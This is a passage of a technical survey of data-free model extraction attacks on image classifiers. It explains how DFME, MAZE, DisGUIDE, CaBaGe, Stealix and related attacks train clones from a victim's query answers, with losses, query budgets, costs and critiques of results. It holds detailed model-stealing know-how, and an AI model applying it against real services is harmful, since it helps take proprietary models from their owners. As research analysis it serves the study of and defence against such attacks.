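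B × [(m + 1) + 5] queries.

DFME uses batches of 256 images and one direction. The generator step takes 512 queries, because the attacker sends each image and an altered copy of it. The clone steps take another 1,280, so each round uses 1,792 queries, and a budget of 20 million queries allows about 11,160 rounds. MAZE uses batches of 128 and ten directions. Each round uses 2,048 queries, so its budget of 30 million allows about 14,650 rounds.

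DFME uses 71% of these queries to train the clone, while MAZE uses only 31% for training and the rest to estimate gradients.

Over a whole DFME attack, the clone trains on about 14.3 million images. Truong and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 victim on a similar number, 10 million, by going through 50,000 labelled images 200 times. Ordinary training like this reuses its labels, but DFME queries the victim for a new label for every image and uses it once. Kariyappa and colleagues reuse the victim's answers by also retraining the clone on earlier images in each round, which needs no extra queries and raised accuracy by an average of 7.3%.

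The first queries are probably the least useful, since an untrained generator produces little more than noise. Thesia and Suthar (2026), in *DiMEx*, call this the cold start problem. Truong and colleagues suggest avoiding it by training a rough clone on surrogate data first and then improving the clone with a generator, but they didn't test this.

Using more directions makes the slope more accurate but leaves fewer queries for the clone. Truong and colleagues measured how many queries DFME needed to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10:

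| Directions per image | Queries, in millions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 16.3 |
| 8 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 20.0 |

Using five directions took more queries than using eight, so some of these differences are probably chance, but very rough slopes seem good enough. Kariyappa and colleagues also got better clones with fewer directions on images of clothing and house numbers, but on CIFAR-10, ten directions worked better than five or one.

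They also ran MAZE with exact slopes, which they could calculate because they owned the victim. With budgets between 1.25 and 20 million queries, the exact slopes improved the clone's accuracy by only 3.8% on average, and with 30 million the difference was negligible.

### Choosing the disagreement loss

MAZE measures disagreement by KL divergence. Truong and colleagues argue that this works badly once the clone's outputs get close to the victim's, because the gradients become too small to train the generator.

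A network calculates a raw score, called a logit, for each class, then converts the logits into probabilities using pᵢ = e^vᵢ / Σⱼ e^vⱼ, where vᵢ is the logit for class i. If the KL divergence uses natural logarithms, its slope with respect to one of the clone's logits is the clone's probability for that class minus the victim's. For example, if the victim gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the clone gives it 0.8, the slope has a size of 0.1. When the clone gives it 0.89, the size is only 0.01, so the signal is ten times weaker.

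DFME uses the L1 loss on logits instead,

L = Σᵢ |vᵢ − sᵢ|,

where v are the victim's logits and s the clone's. The slope with respect to each of the clone's logits is 1 or −1 however close the two models are, unless they match exactly.

The victim returns probabilities, so the attacker has to recover the logits from them. The logarithm of each probability equals the logit minus a constant shared by all classes. For example, logits of 2, 0 and −2 give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, whose natural logarithms are −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14. Subtracting the average of these logarithms, −2.14, recovers 2, 0 and −2. The recovery is exact if the victim's logits average zero, which was very nearly true for three networks that Truong and colleagues checked.

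Both choices made a large difference on CIFAR-10:

| Loss | CIFAR-10, 20 million queries | SVHN, 2 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| L1 on recovered logits | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| L1 without subtracting the average | 73.2% | 94.4% |
| KL divergence | 76.7% | 84.7% |

Truong and colleagues' explanation is less certain than these results. They found that the measured slopes shrank much more under KL divergence as the clone improved, but they say they can't prove this rigorously without further assumptions. The L1 loss also seems to help the clone directly. In *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained their generator without using disagreement, so small slopes of the disagreement loss couldn't affect it. Their clone still reached only 75.8% with KL divergence, compared with 88.5% with L1. This may be because L1 gives more weight to differences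 between unlikely classes, which hardly affect KL divergence.

### Results, and how well they hold up

The main results on the two datasets that both papers used are:

| Attack | Victim's task | Queries | Victim's accuracy | Clone's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | CIFAR-10 | 20 million | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| DFME | CIFAR-10 | 30 million | 95.5% | 89.9% |
| MAZE | CIFAR-10 | 30 million | 92.3% | 89.9% |
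| DFME | SVHN | 2 million | 96.2% | 95.2% |
| MAZE | SVHN | 30 million | 95.3% | 94.3% |

Even random inputs produce a fairly good clone on SVHN, so the generator's results on that task are less impressive than they look. Almost all of the clone's accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from the generator, because random inputs don't produce a fairly good clone there.

Other researchers have had mixed success in reproducing these attacks. Truong and colleagues reached at most 45.6% accuracy when they tried to reproduce MAZE on CIFAR-10, and they report that their request for its code was declined. DFME reached 86.9% when Liu and colleagues reran it against a slightly weaker victim. But Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara (2021), in *MEGEX*, averaged only 80.6% over five runs, even though they restarted any run whose accuracy was still below 40% after 10 million queries.

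A real attacker would not have known to restart those runs, because noticing the failure requires labelled test images from the victim's task. For the same reason, they would struggle to tune the attack. Truong and colleagues say that accuracy can be sensitive to the settings, and that their query counts leave out the queries used to find good ones.

The attacker also has trouble knowing when to stop. The generator's images change every time the attacker updates it, so the clone's accuracy on real images can swing widely. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) reports that, in a later attack of the same type, the clone was 51.4% accurate on CIFAR-10 after 7.4 million queries and 74.1% accurate after 8.8 million. An attacker with no real data could not detect this difference. Nguyen and colleagues train the generator to keep features its images share from round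 to round, which made accuracy much steadier and up to 10.3% higher.

Generated queries work less well than good surrogate data. Truong and colleagues got a better CIFAR-10 clone from at most 50,000 CIFAR-100 photographs than from DFME, which used 400 times as many queries. A generator works better when the available data is unsuitable. When Kariyappa and colleagues cloned a clothing classifier, MAZE reached 82.9% accuracy, while querying with handwritten digits reached only 47.3%.

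### Why meaningless images teach the clone

Truong and colleagues saw no resemblance between their generated images and CIFAR-10 photographs. In MAZE's images, a viewer cannot tell an object from its background.

The clone can learn from such images because the victim responds to features such as curves and textures wherever they appear. A clone of a bird classifier can learn from images of teapots for the same reason.

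Random noise contains few features of this kind because its neighbouring pixels are unrelated. A generator's images are smoother, partly because its convolutional layers calculate each pixel from a small neighbourhood, which tends to make nearby pixels related. When Liu and colleagues removed these layers, the clone did no better than with random noise.

They also compared six sources of queries against a CIFAR-10 victim that was 93.0% accurate. For each source, they calculated the entropy of the victim's average answer, which is high if the images are spread evenly over the victim's classes. The third column gives the number of equally common classes that would have the same entropy.

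| Queries | Entropy | Equivalent number of classes | Clone's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | 1.51 bits | 2.9 | 18.4% |
| House numbers | 1.59 bits | 3.0 | 36.9% |
| Random noise | 1.73 bits | 3.3 | 32.8% |
| Liu and colleagues' generator | 2.81 bits | 7.0 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.12 bits | 8.7 | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.32 bits | 10.0 | 92.5% |

Photographs of faces did worse than noise, so realism isn't enough. The generator's images looked nothing like the victim's training data but worked about as well as CIFAR-100. Liu and colleagues conclude that the spread over classes matters most, though six sources are not much evidence for this. They also acknowledge that DFME works well even though its images have relatively low entropy, and suggest that difficult images can make up for a narrower spread.

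Realistic images may still reduce the number of queries needed. Kariyappa and colleagues used 100 training examples to greatly reduce queries by adding a third network, a critic, that rewarded the generator for making images similar to those examples. The generator's output began to look like clothes, cars and road signs. But the more relevant features in these images may have helped more than their realism.

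### When the generator repeats itself

The min-max formula rewards the generator for images that cause disagreement, but not for variety. If one kind of image causes a lot of disagreement, the generator can score well by producing that kind over and over. This is called mode collapse, and it is a familiar problem with GANs. *Large-Scale Generative Data-Free Distillation* (2020) gives an example in which a generator learned to draw realistic cars, but only red ones.

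In an extraction attack, collapse leaves the clone with few examples of some classes, and it can make the clone forget what it learned from earlier images while it trains on the current kind. Retraining on old images, as in MAZE, mainly addresses the forgetting.

Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, looked at how one generator's images were distributed over the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Three classes had very few images. To even them out, they added a diversity loss for the generator to minimise,

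Σⱼ αⱼ log αⱼ,

where αⱼ is the clone's average probability for class j over a batch. This is the entropy of the average prediction with its sign reversed, so it is lowest when the predictions are spread evenly over the classes. The calculation uses the clone's predictions, so it takes no queries. Adding this loss raised the clone's accuracy by about 6 points.

A batch of identical images would get a perfect score on this loss if the clone considered each image equally likely to belong to any class. Liu and colleagues tried a version that counts only the clone's top class for each image, but the original worked better, so this flaw may not matter much in practice.

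Other attacks use several generators. In *Large-Scale Generative Data-Free Distillation*, each generator covers its own set of classes. *CaBaGe* divides every batch among its generators, so if one produces too many images of a class, the others can produce fewer. Correcting the balance later, while training the clone, seems less effective. *IDEAL* (2022) reports that weighting the classes differently could not fully make up for an uneven set of synthetic images.

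Liu and colleagues dropped disagreement from the generator's training, leaving only the diversity loss. With 20 million queries to a CIFAR-10 victim, their clone reached 88.5% accuracy, compared with 86.9% for their rerun of DFME. This result casts some doubt on the idea that queries should expose disagreement. Part of the gain may come from using every query to train the clone, since their generator needs no slopes from the victim, but they also found that queries beyond 10 million added little. With this many queries, the clone's accuracy seems to depend mostly on having varied images, though disagreement might matter more when queries are scarce.

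### Victims that publish their slopes

Some services return an explanation with each prediction, showing which parts of an image affected the result. The simplest kind, called Vanilla Gradient, gives the slope of each class's probability with respect to every pixel. MAZE and DFME have to estimate this same information about the victim.

Miura and colleagues used it in an attack called MEGEX. The attacker combines the published slopes with the clone's own and gets ∂L/∂x exactly, from a single query per image. A round then costs 256 × (1 + 5) = 1,536 queries, or six-sevenths of what DFME needs. The better slopes mattered much more than this saving. The table shows the clone's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 over five runs, with the L1 loss:

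| Queries | DFME | MEGEX |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 33.6% | 72.1% |
| 10 million | 74.5% | 90.4% |
| 20 million | 80.6% | 92.3% |

Miura and colleagues got worse results with DFME than the 88.1% Truong and colleagues reported, which exaggerates MEGEX's advantage, but MEGEX beat that figure too. On SVHN, explanations made no difference, and both attacks reached 92.5% with 2 million queries.

These gains seem to contradict Kariyappa and colleagues, who found that exact slopes hardly helped. MAZE's KL divergence loss could explain the difference. When Miura and colleagues used the same loss on CIFAR-10, MEGEX and DFME both finished at 72.1%. MAZE also averages ten directions per image, so its estimates had less room to improve than DFME's.

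The attack needs gradients for every class, which for CIFAR-10 means 30,720 numbers per query. A service that explained only its top prediction would reveal much less. Miura and colleagues did not test explanations that average or smooth the gradients, such as SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, so it isn't clear how many real services the attack would work against.

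## How far can the cost of generated queries be cut?

DFME and MAZE use many of their queries to estimate gradients through the victim. Newer attacks avoid these queries by training two clones, along with a generator that produces images on which they disagree. The attacker owns both clones, so they can compute the generator's training gradients exactly without querying the victim.

This, together with better reuse of old answers, has cut the number of soft-label queries needed for 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 20 million to about 3 million. *DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 20 million queries could cost up to $100,000, or half a cent each. At that price, 3 million would still cost about $15,000. Attackers who start with no data still get poor clones with a few hundred thousand queries or fewer.

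### Replacing the victim with a second clone

DFME's generator tries to increase L(V(x), C(x)), the disagreement between the victim and the clone on an image x. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* replaces this with

L(C₁(x), C₂(x)),

the disagreement between two clones. One round of the attack, called Dual Students, goes as follows:

1. The generator produces a batch of images, and the attacker adjusts it to increase the disagreement between the clones.
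2. The generator produces a fresh batch, and the attacker sends it to the victim.
3. The attacker trains both clones on the victim's answers, then repeats steps 2 and 3 four more times before going back to step 1.

Only step 2 queries the victim. Training the second clone takes extra computation but no extra queries, because both clones learn from the same answers. A round therefore takes 1,280 queries instead of DFME's 1,792, or five-sevenths as many.

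Dual Students reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 6.4 million soft-label queries, while DFME needed 11.6 million. Five-sevenths of DFME's total would be 8.3 million, so the measured saving was larger than that. More accurate slopes probably explain the rest of the saving. The slopes from two clones were closer than DFME's to the true slopes, which the researchers could calculate because they owned the victim.

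The method also works with hard labels, which hide the small probability shifts that DFME relies on. The clones still output full probabilities, so the attacker can measure their disagreement as before. The attacker uses the victim's top class only as the label for training the clones. On CIFAR-10, Dual Students reached 78.7% with hard labels, compared with 68.4% for a version of DFME adapted to them.

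### When both clones are wrong

The method assumes that images which divide the clones are also images on which the clones differ from the victim. If the clones give different answers, they can't both match the victim, so at least one has something to learn. The triangle inequality expresses this as

‖C₁(x) − C₂(x)‖ ≤ ‖C₁(x) − V(x)‖ + ‖C₂(x) − V(x)‖.

The clones' disagreement is therefore never more than their combined error. But it can be much less, as in this example, which gives each model's probability for "cat":

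| Image | Victim | Clone 1 | Clone 2 | Disagreement | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The generator gets a higher reward for image B than for image A, although both clones are badly wrong about A. If both clones gave A a probability of 0.9, the generator would get no reward for producing it. *Dual Student Networks* argues that increasing disagreement between the clones ensures that one clone moves further from the victim, but going from A to B increases disagreement while bringing both clones closer to the victim.

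Shared mistakes are quite likely, because the clones have the same architecture and train on the same images and answers. In DisGUIDE, almost the only difference between them is their random starting weights. The committee in Army of Thieves would also miss mistakes that all its members share, even though they have different architectures. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that their clones could come to agree completely on wrong answers. They never saw this happen and suggest restarting the attack if it does, but an attacker without real test images would have trouble noticing.

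Clones can also disagree on probabilities when both match the victim's label. If the victim's label is "cat" and two clones give "cat" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, both already choose the right class, and a hard label can't show which probability is closer to the victim's.

### Spreading the queries over the classes

Sanyal and colleagues had already removed the queries for slopes without using a second clone. The generator in their attack, DFMS-HL, minimises

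adversarial loss + λ × class-diversity loss.

The diversity loss rewards batches whose images the clone assigns evenly across the victim's classes. The adversarial loss, as in a GAN, rewards images that a discriminator network can't distinguish from a set of example images. Neither loss involves the victim or rewards disagreement.

The attacker first trains the generator to imitate the examples, then spends 100,000 queries on two preliminary clones. The first helps make the generator's images more varied, and the second is the starting point for the final clone. The attacker then alternates single training steps on the generator and the clone, using about 8 million hard-label queries on CIFAR-10. The only earlier attack that Sanyal and colleagues found for the same setting used 4 billion.

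Sanyal and colleagues call the attack data-free, but the results depend heavily on the example images:

| Victim's task | Victim's accuracy | Example images | Clone's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | Randomly drawn shapes | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | Photographs from 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | Photographs from 40 CIFAR-100 classes | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.5% | Randomly drawn shapes | 43.6% |
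| CIFAR-100 | 78.5% | CIFAR-10 photographs | 72.8% |

The photographs are surrogate data, which the paper calls proxy data. The 40 classes don't overlap with CIFAR-10's, but the two datasets are closely related. Only the attack with drawn shapes is close to data-free. On CIFAR-100, that attack reached little more than half the victim's accuracy, although it was the first extraction of its kind to work on 100 classes.

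The attack works fairly well even when the examples don't resemble the victim's data. With house numbers or celebrity faces as examples, the CIFAR-10 clone reached about 85%, roughly the same as with shapes. Liu and colleagues' clone did far worse when they sent photographs of faces directly to the victim. The attacks differ in other ways, but the diversity loss probably pushes the generator well beyond its examples.

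### Combining disagreement, diversity and replay

DisGUIDE rewards the generator for both disagreement and diversity. Its loss is

L_D + λ L_div,

where L_div is the diversity loss from DFMS-HL. L_D is the standard deviation of the two clones' probabilities, averaged over the images with its sign reversed. For two clones, the standard deviation is proportional to the gap between their probabilities.

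The attacker also stores up to a million past images with the victim's answers and, after each new batch, trains the clones on three batches from this store. This is called replay, and MAZE uses a similar method.

With 20 million soft-label queries on CIFAR-10, DisGUIDE reached 94.0% accuracy, compared with 95.5% for the victim. A version with 8 million queries reached 93.4%, so the additional 12 million added only 0.6 percentage points. DisGUIDE matched DFME's 88.1% with 3.1 million queries. With hard labels, it matched DFMS-HL's 84.5% after about 4 million queries and reached 87.9% after 8 million.

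Dual Students uses neither the diversity loss nor replay. This made a moderate difference on CIFAR-10 but a much larger one on CIFAR-100, where Dual Students reached 45.3% with soft labels and 9.8% with hard labels. DisGUIDE reached 69.5% and 58.7% against the same kind of victim, with half as many queries. *Dual Student Networks* attributes its CIFAR-100 results to an uneven spread of classes among the generated images, because nothing in its loss stops the generator from finding all its confusing images in a few classes.

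Replay may also explain why the two attacks divide training differently between clone and generator. Dual Students takes five clone steps for each generator step, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.3% to 66.6% with only one clone step. DisGUIDE sends only one new batch to the victim per generator step, but replay gives its clones three more batches to train on.

The best evidence that disagreement itself helps comes from adding it to a finished attack. *Dual Student Networks* took a clone made with DFMS-HL, added an untrained second clone and generator, and trained them with another million queries. This raised hard-label accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.6% to 85.1%. The original attack had already used about 20 million queries, so another million of the same kind would probably not have added that much. The result suggests that disagreement can still help once the images are varied, although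 Liu and colleagues had matched DFME without it, which suggested that variety was enough.

DisGUIDE may work less well against an unfamiliar service. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that its experiments scale the victim's inputs to between −1 and 1, the range the generator produces, although a real attacker might not know the right range. Without this scaling, they measured 81.8% for DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10 with 10 million hard-label queries. Their own attack, MetaDFME, which also uses two clones, reached 85.2% under the same conditions.

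### Filtering images before querying

*CaBaGe* uses eight generators, trained with the same two losses as DisGUIDE, to produce 1,000 images before each batch of queries. The attacker sends 250 of these, balancing them across the predicted classes and choosing the images in each class on which the clones disagree most.

The attack also changes the replay by giving each class its own store. When a store is full, the attacker tends to discard the images that are easiest for the clones. In the hard-label tests, the attacker doesn't know how many classes there are, so it adds an output to the clones whenever the victim returns a new label. *Dual Student Networks* had also tried this, and lost about 4 points on CIFAR-10.

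*CaBaGe* reached 94.4% on CIFAR-10 with soft labels and 89.3% with hard labels, 0.3 and 1.4 points higher than DisGUIDE with the same budgets. On CIFAR-100, the gains were larger, at 6.5 and 5.7 points, and with soft labels it matched DisGUIDE's accuracy using 2.4 million queries instead of 10 million.

The filter probably contributed little to this. The researchers added the components one at a time in 17 tests with small budgets. The filter, added last, raised average accuracy in eight tests and lowered it in nine. They conclude that every component improves accuracy, but these averages don't support that for the filter. It did often reduce variation between runs.

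The effect of more replay varied widely between tests. In one test on handwritten digits with 25,000 queries, raising the number of replayed batches from 3 to 12 increased the accuracy of DisGUIDE's clone from 18.1% to 74.1%. On CIFAR-10 with 250,000 queries, the same change added only 4 percentage points. In some other tests, more replay made the clone worse.

### Attacks with tens of thousands of queries

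Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, aim for much smaller budgets. Their attack, QEDG, uses a single clone and looks for images near its decision boundaries, where a half-trained clone is most likely to differ from the victim. The generator's loss has three parts:

L_clf + 5 L_harm + 0.7 L_div.

- L_clf is a classification loss. It is low when the clone assigns each image to a class chosen in advance.
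- L_harm, the "harmony loss", is the variance of the clone's probabilities across the classes. It is lowest when every class is equally likely.
- L_div is low when images of the same class differ from each other. It therefore measures variety within a class, whereas the diversity loss in DFMS-HL measures balance between classes.

By itself, the harmony loss would draw every image towards the point where all the classes meet, because it is lowest when the class probabilities are equal. With three classes, its value is 0.22 for probabilities of 1, 0 and 0, 0.06 for 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and zero for three equal probabilities. Pei and colleagues add L_div to spread the images along the boundaries between pairs of classes.

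Pei and colleagues also get extra training images without extra queries. If the clone and the victim give an image the same label, the attacker flips or rotates it and trains the clone on the altered copy with that label. Such images probably lie some distance from the victim's decision boundaries, so a small change is unlikely to change the label. When Pei and colleagues checked, the victim usually gave the altered copy the same label. If the two models label an image differently, the attacker leaves it unaltered and gives it five times as much weight in training.

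With 30,000 hard-label queries, the CIFAR-10 clone reached 43.9% accuracy. The strongest method it was compared with reached 39.5% with 50,000. Most of the clone's accuracy came from the variety of its queries. Adding only L_div to the classification loss gave 40.8%, while adding only the harmony loss gave 23.1%. Adding the harmony loss to L_div lowered accuracy by 2 points without the altered copies and raised it by 1.9 points with them. These results only weakly support the idea that the generator should target decision boundaries.

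Budgets this small are easy to miscount. *CaBaGe* reports that the published code for IDEAL, another attack designed for few queries, sends the victim altered copies of each image but counts them as one query. On CIFAR-10, one image can have 162 versions. Without the copies, IDEAL reached 20.4% with 250,000 queries. Pei and colleagues report 33.9% for IDEAL with 50,000 queries, but that count may leave out the altered copies. If so, QEDG's lead over IDEAL is larger than it appears.

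Starting with a generator that already produces realistic images also saves early queries. Thesia and Suthar used a pre-trained diffusion model and report 52.1% agreement on house numbers after 2,000 queries.

### Comparing the attacks on CIFAR-10

These are the reported results against victims with the same architecture, ResNet-34. The victims were 94–96% accurate where the papers give a figure.

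| Attack | Labels | Queries | Attacker's starting data | Clone's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | Soft | 20 million | None | 88.1% |
| DFMS-SL (soft-label version of DFMS-HL) | Soft | 20 million | Drawn shapes | 91.2% |
| Dual Students | Soft | 20 million | None | 91.3% |
| DisGUIDE | Soft | 20 million | None | 94.0% |
| *CaBaGe* | Soft | 20 million | None | 94.4% |
| Dual Students | Hard | 20 million | None | 78.7% |
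| MetaDFME | Hard | 10 million | None | 85.2% |
| DFMS-HL | Hard | 8 million | Drawn shapes | 84.5% |
| DFMS-HL | Hard | 8 million | Photographs from 40 CIFAR-100 classes | 92.1% |
| DisGUIDE | Hard | 8 million | None | 87.9% |
| *CaBaGe* | Hard | 8 million | None | 89.3% |
| *CaBaGe* | Hard | 250,000 | None | 26.0% |
| QEDG | Hard | 30,000 | None | 43.9% |

The attack that started with photographs achieved the best hard-label result. The choice of starting data affected results more than any improvement to the generator since 2022.

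Some of the gains may come from averaging two clones rather than from better queries. Dual Students and DisGUIDE report the accuracy of the averaged pair, which is usually higher than that of one clone, while DFME reports the accuracy of a single clone.

The last two rows are hard to reconcile, because QEDG did better with about an eighth of the queries. It used a larger generator and a smaller clone, and it trained on all its stored images in every round. Nobody has run the two attacks under the same conditions, so it isn't clear which of these differences matters.

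### Photographs instead of a generator

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024) drop the generator in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*. Their attack, E3, reached 94.4% on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 soft-label queries, while their rerun of DFME reached 40.6% with 20 million, 200 times as many. E3 also took about a fifth of the computing time.

E3 combines four simple techniques:

- Choosing by class name. A language model turns the names of the victim's classes and of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into lists of numbers, and the attacker takes more photographs from the ImageNet classes whose names are closest in meaning to the victim's.
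- Training on small images first. The victim sees the full picture, but the clone trains on smaller crops until the last few rounds. This saves computing time.
- Softening the answers. The attacker applies a very high temperature to both models' probabilities, so that the clone also learns from the differences between unlikely classes.
- Adjusting after the attack. Once the clone is in use, it adapts its last layer to the unlabelled images it receives.

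The attacker can use the third technique without the victim's raw scores by taking the logarithm of each probability, dividing by the temperature and converting the results back into probabilities. Zhu and colleagues present this conversion as new to extraction, but Truong and colleagues had already used the same logarithm to recover logits for DFME.

The comparison with DFME favors E3, which starts with over a million real photographs, their labels and the names of the victim's classes. DFME starts with none of these. ImageNet's overlap with CIFAR-10 also helps E3.

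The DFME baseline, at 40.6%, is also very weak. DFME is hard to reproduce, and Nguyen and colleagues got only 59.1% with 30 million queries, but all the other reruns described above scored higher than 40.6%. Against DFME's original 88.1%, E3's lead would be about 6 points. DisGUIDE and *CaBaGe*, which Zhu and colleagues didn't test, match E3's accuracy.

E3 still needs far fewer queries than DisGUIDE and *CaBaGe*, which used 200 times as many to reach about the same accuracy. At half a cent each, E3's queries would cost $500 instead of $100,000. But Truong and colleagues had already found, with CIFAR-100, that querying with photographs has this advantage.

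Choosing the photographs by class name raised accuracy by only 0.37 points over random ImageNet photographs, so an attacker who didn't know the class names could have done almost as well. Adjusting the clone after the attack added 0.02 points. The training methods seem to matter more. In a separate test with 50,000 in-distribution queries, E3 reached 95.5% and Knockoff Nets 91.6%.

The softening step needs soft labels. Zhu and colleagues tested E3 only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ImageNet has plenty of relevant images for both. An attacker copying a model for medical scans might have no comparable pool of images, and the results above suggest that a generator would then need millions of queries.

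## Can the attacker infer what the training data looked like?

Generators that start from noise usually need millions of queries, partly because they have no initial information about what the victim's inputs look like. The attacker can instead use the victim's answers as evidence of what its training data looked like. If the victim classifies an image as a stop sign with high confidence, the image probably has something in common with the stop signs in the victim's training data, so the attacker can look for more images like it.

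An attacker can infer to some extent what the training data looked like. In one set of tests, feedback from the victim raised the clone's accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. But much of these attacks' success comes from what the attacker has before the first query, such as a real example of each class, the class names, or an image generator trained on a huge collection of pictures.

### Reconstructing an average image

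Gong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *INVERSENET*, trained a network to run the victim backwards, so that it takes an answer and outputs an image that could have produced it. The attack has four stages:

1. Choose a varied set of public images with a k-centre rule, send them to the victim, and train a first clone on the hard labels.
2. Find the public images that the clone classifies most securely, meaning those that need the most added noise before its answer changes. Send these to the victim too.
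3. Train the inversion network on the images from stage 2 and the victim's answers, then use it to produce an image for each class. For the second of five classes, its input is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0).
4. Rotate, crop and blur these images to make more, send them to the victim, and retrain the clone.

Stage 2 reverses the boundary-distance rule in ActiveThief, which picks the images that need the least noise.

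The reconstructions probably contain less of the training data than you might expect from the name. With hard labels, the inversion network gets the same input for every image in a class, so it can learn only one output per class. If its loss is squared error, the best output is the average of the images in that class. The attacker would then get a blurred average of the public images that the victim labels as stop signs, which could look quite unlike the stop signs in the victim's training data.

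The pool therefore affects how close the result gets to the training data. When the attacker copied a digit classifier using handwritten letters, picking securely classified images instead of random ones reduced the reconstruction error by 29%. The same method reduced the error by less than 1% when the attacker copied a CIFAR-10 classifier using ImageNet photographs.

With 10,000 hard-label queries, agreement was 93.2% on digits, 86.1% on traffic signs and 75.4% on CIFAR-10. The traffic-sign figure may be too high, because 9,000 queries split almost the same way gave only 75.6%. Gong and colleagues report that the attack beat Knockoff Nets and ActiveThief at every budget, but the reconstructed images contributed little to this, and most of the clone's ability came from the public images. Leaving out the reconstructed images lowered agreement by about 2 points, and using 4,000 of them instead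 of 1,000 made almost no difference.

### What a text-to-image model adds

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. It can make a new image by starting with pure noise and removing a little at a time, guided by a text prompt. Stable Diffusion, which the attacks below use, was trained on a vast number of captioned pictures. Attackers can download it, so they don't have to use queries to the victim to train a generator to produce textures like fur or tarmac.

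In statistical terms, the model supplies a prior p(x), the probability of image x before any queries. By Bayes' rule, the probability of x among the images that the victim puts in class c is

p(x | victim answers c) = p(x) · P(victim answers c | x) / P(victim answers c).

If p(x) is almost zero for the kind of image in the victim's training data, the victim's answers can't make up for it.

Suppose the victim classifies land use in satellite images, and the attacker generates images with the prompt "a photo of a river". Perhaps 99% of them show a river from the bank and 1% show one from above, and the victim labels 30% of the bank views and 90% of the aerial views as "river". If the attacker keeps only the images labeled "river", the share of aerial views rises from 1% to just 2.9%. With a prompt that produces 80% aerial views, the same filter would raise the share to 92%. Changing the prompt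 therefore helps much more than filtering the images.

Shao, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Code Augmentation Based on Stable Diffusion for Data-free Substitute Attacks*, saw this problem when they used class names as prompts. The generated images included drawings, landscapes, close-ups and pictures of text, and for some CIFAR-100 classes the victim recognised fewer than 10% of the images. Their attack adds slight noise to each image and keeps the image if the victim's answer stays the same. It then makes variations on the kept images.

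Shao and colleagues describe the noise test as finding likely training data, because networks tend to classify their training images more robustly. But the candidates are newly generated images, so the test can only find ones that the victim classifies robustly. Finding ten such images for each CIFAR-10 class took 269 hard-label queries. The results are hard to compare with those of other attacks because Shao and colleagues measured how often adversarial images made using the clone fooled the victim, rather than the clone's accuracy.

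*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* lists this attack as data-free. The attacker starts with no images but uses Stable Diffusion, which was trained on far more images than the attacker in Knockoff Nets had.

### How Stealix evolves its prompts

*Stealix* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the victim's answers to improve the prompts. The attacker doesn't know the class names but has one real image from each class, called the seed. The victim returns hard labels.

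The attack handles one class at a time. It works with groups of three images: the seed, a generated image that the victim put in the class, and a generated image that the victim put in some other class. In the first round, each group has only the seed. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Find a prompt for each group that matches the seed and the accepted image but not the rejected one.
2. Generate ten images from each prompt and send them to the victim.
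3. Score each prompt by how many of its images the victim put in the class.
4. Form new groups from the best ones, and start again.

Step 1 uses a pair of networks that turn images and text into comparable lists of numbers. Write I(x) for the list for image x, T(p) for the list for prompt p, and cos for their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The attacker adjusts the prompt to minimise the sum, over the images in the group, of

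- 1 − cos(I(x), T(p)) if the victim put x in the class
- max(0, cos(I(x), T(p))) if it did not.

The score in step 3 is called prompt consistency. For M images x₁ to x_M generated from one prompt, and a target class c, it is

PC = (1/M) Σᵢ 1[V(xᵢ) = c],

where the bracket counts 1 if the victim's answer is c and 0 otherwise. If the victim puts seven of the ten images in the class, the score is 0.7. The clone later trains on all of these images, so scoring takes no extra queries.

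Step 4 is a genetic algorithm. It keeps the best group unchanged and makes the others by swapping images between high-scoring groups, sometimes substituting a random image from those already collected. With ten groups, each round takes 100 queries per class, so the main budget of 500 queries per class allows five rounds.

In one test, the seed for the class "person" also showed a large dog. The first prompt contained "beagle" and "collie", produced images of dogs, and scored 0. The attack then used one of those images as the rejected image and found a prompt that scored 1. Most of the prompts are strings of words that a person would be unlikely to write.

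### Does prompt consistency track the training data?

Zhuang and colleagues compared each prompt's score with the distance between its images and the victim's training data. The rank correlation was −0.63 for satellite images (EuroSAT), −0.64 for everyday photographs (PASCAL), −0.73 for CIFAR-10 and −0.88 for DomainNet, which mixes photographs, paintings and sketches. A value of −1 would mean a higher score always went with a smaller distance.

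These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the distance was calculated from the same features that the victim's final layer uses to choose the class. Images that the victim puts in a class will therefore tend to have features close to those of that class's training images, even if the images look quite different to a person.

In a second, more convincing test, Zhuang and colleagues trained separate clones on images from a high-scoring prompt and a low-scoring one, using the same number of images from each and only images that the victim had accepted. The high-scoring prompt gave the better clone on all four datasets.

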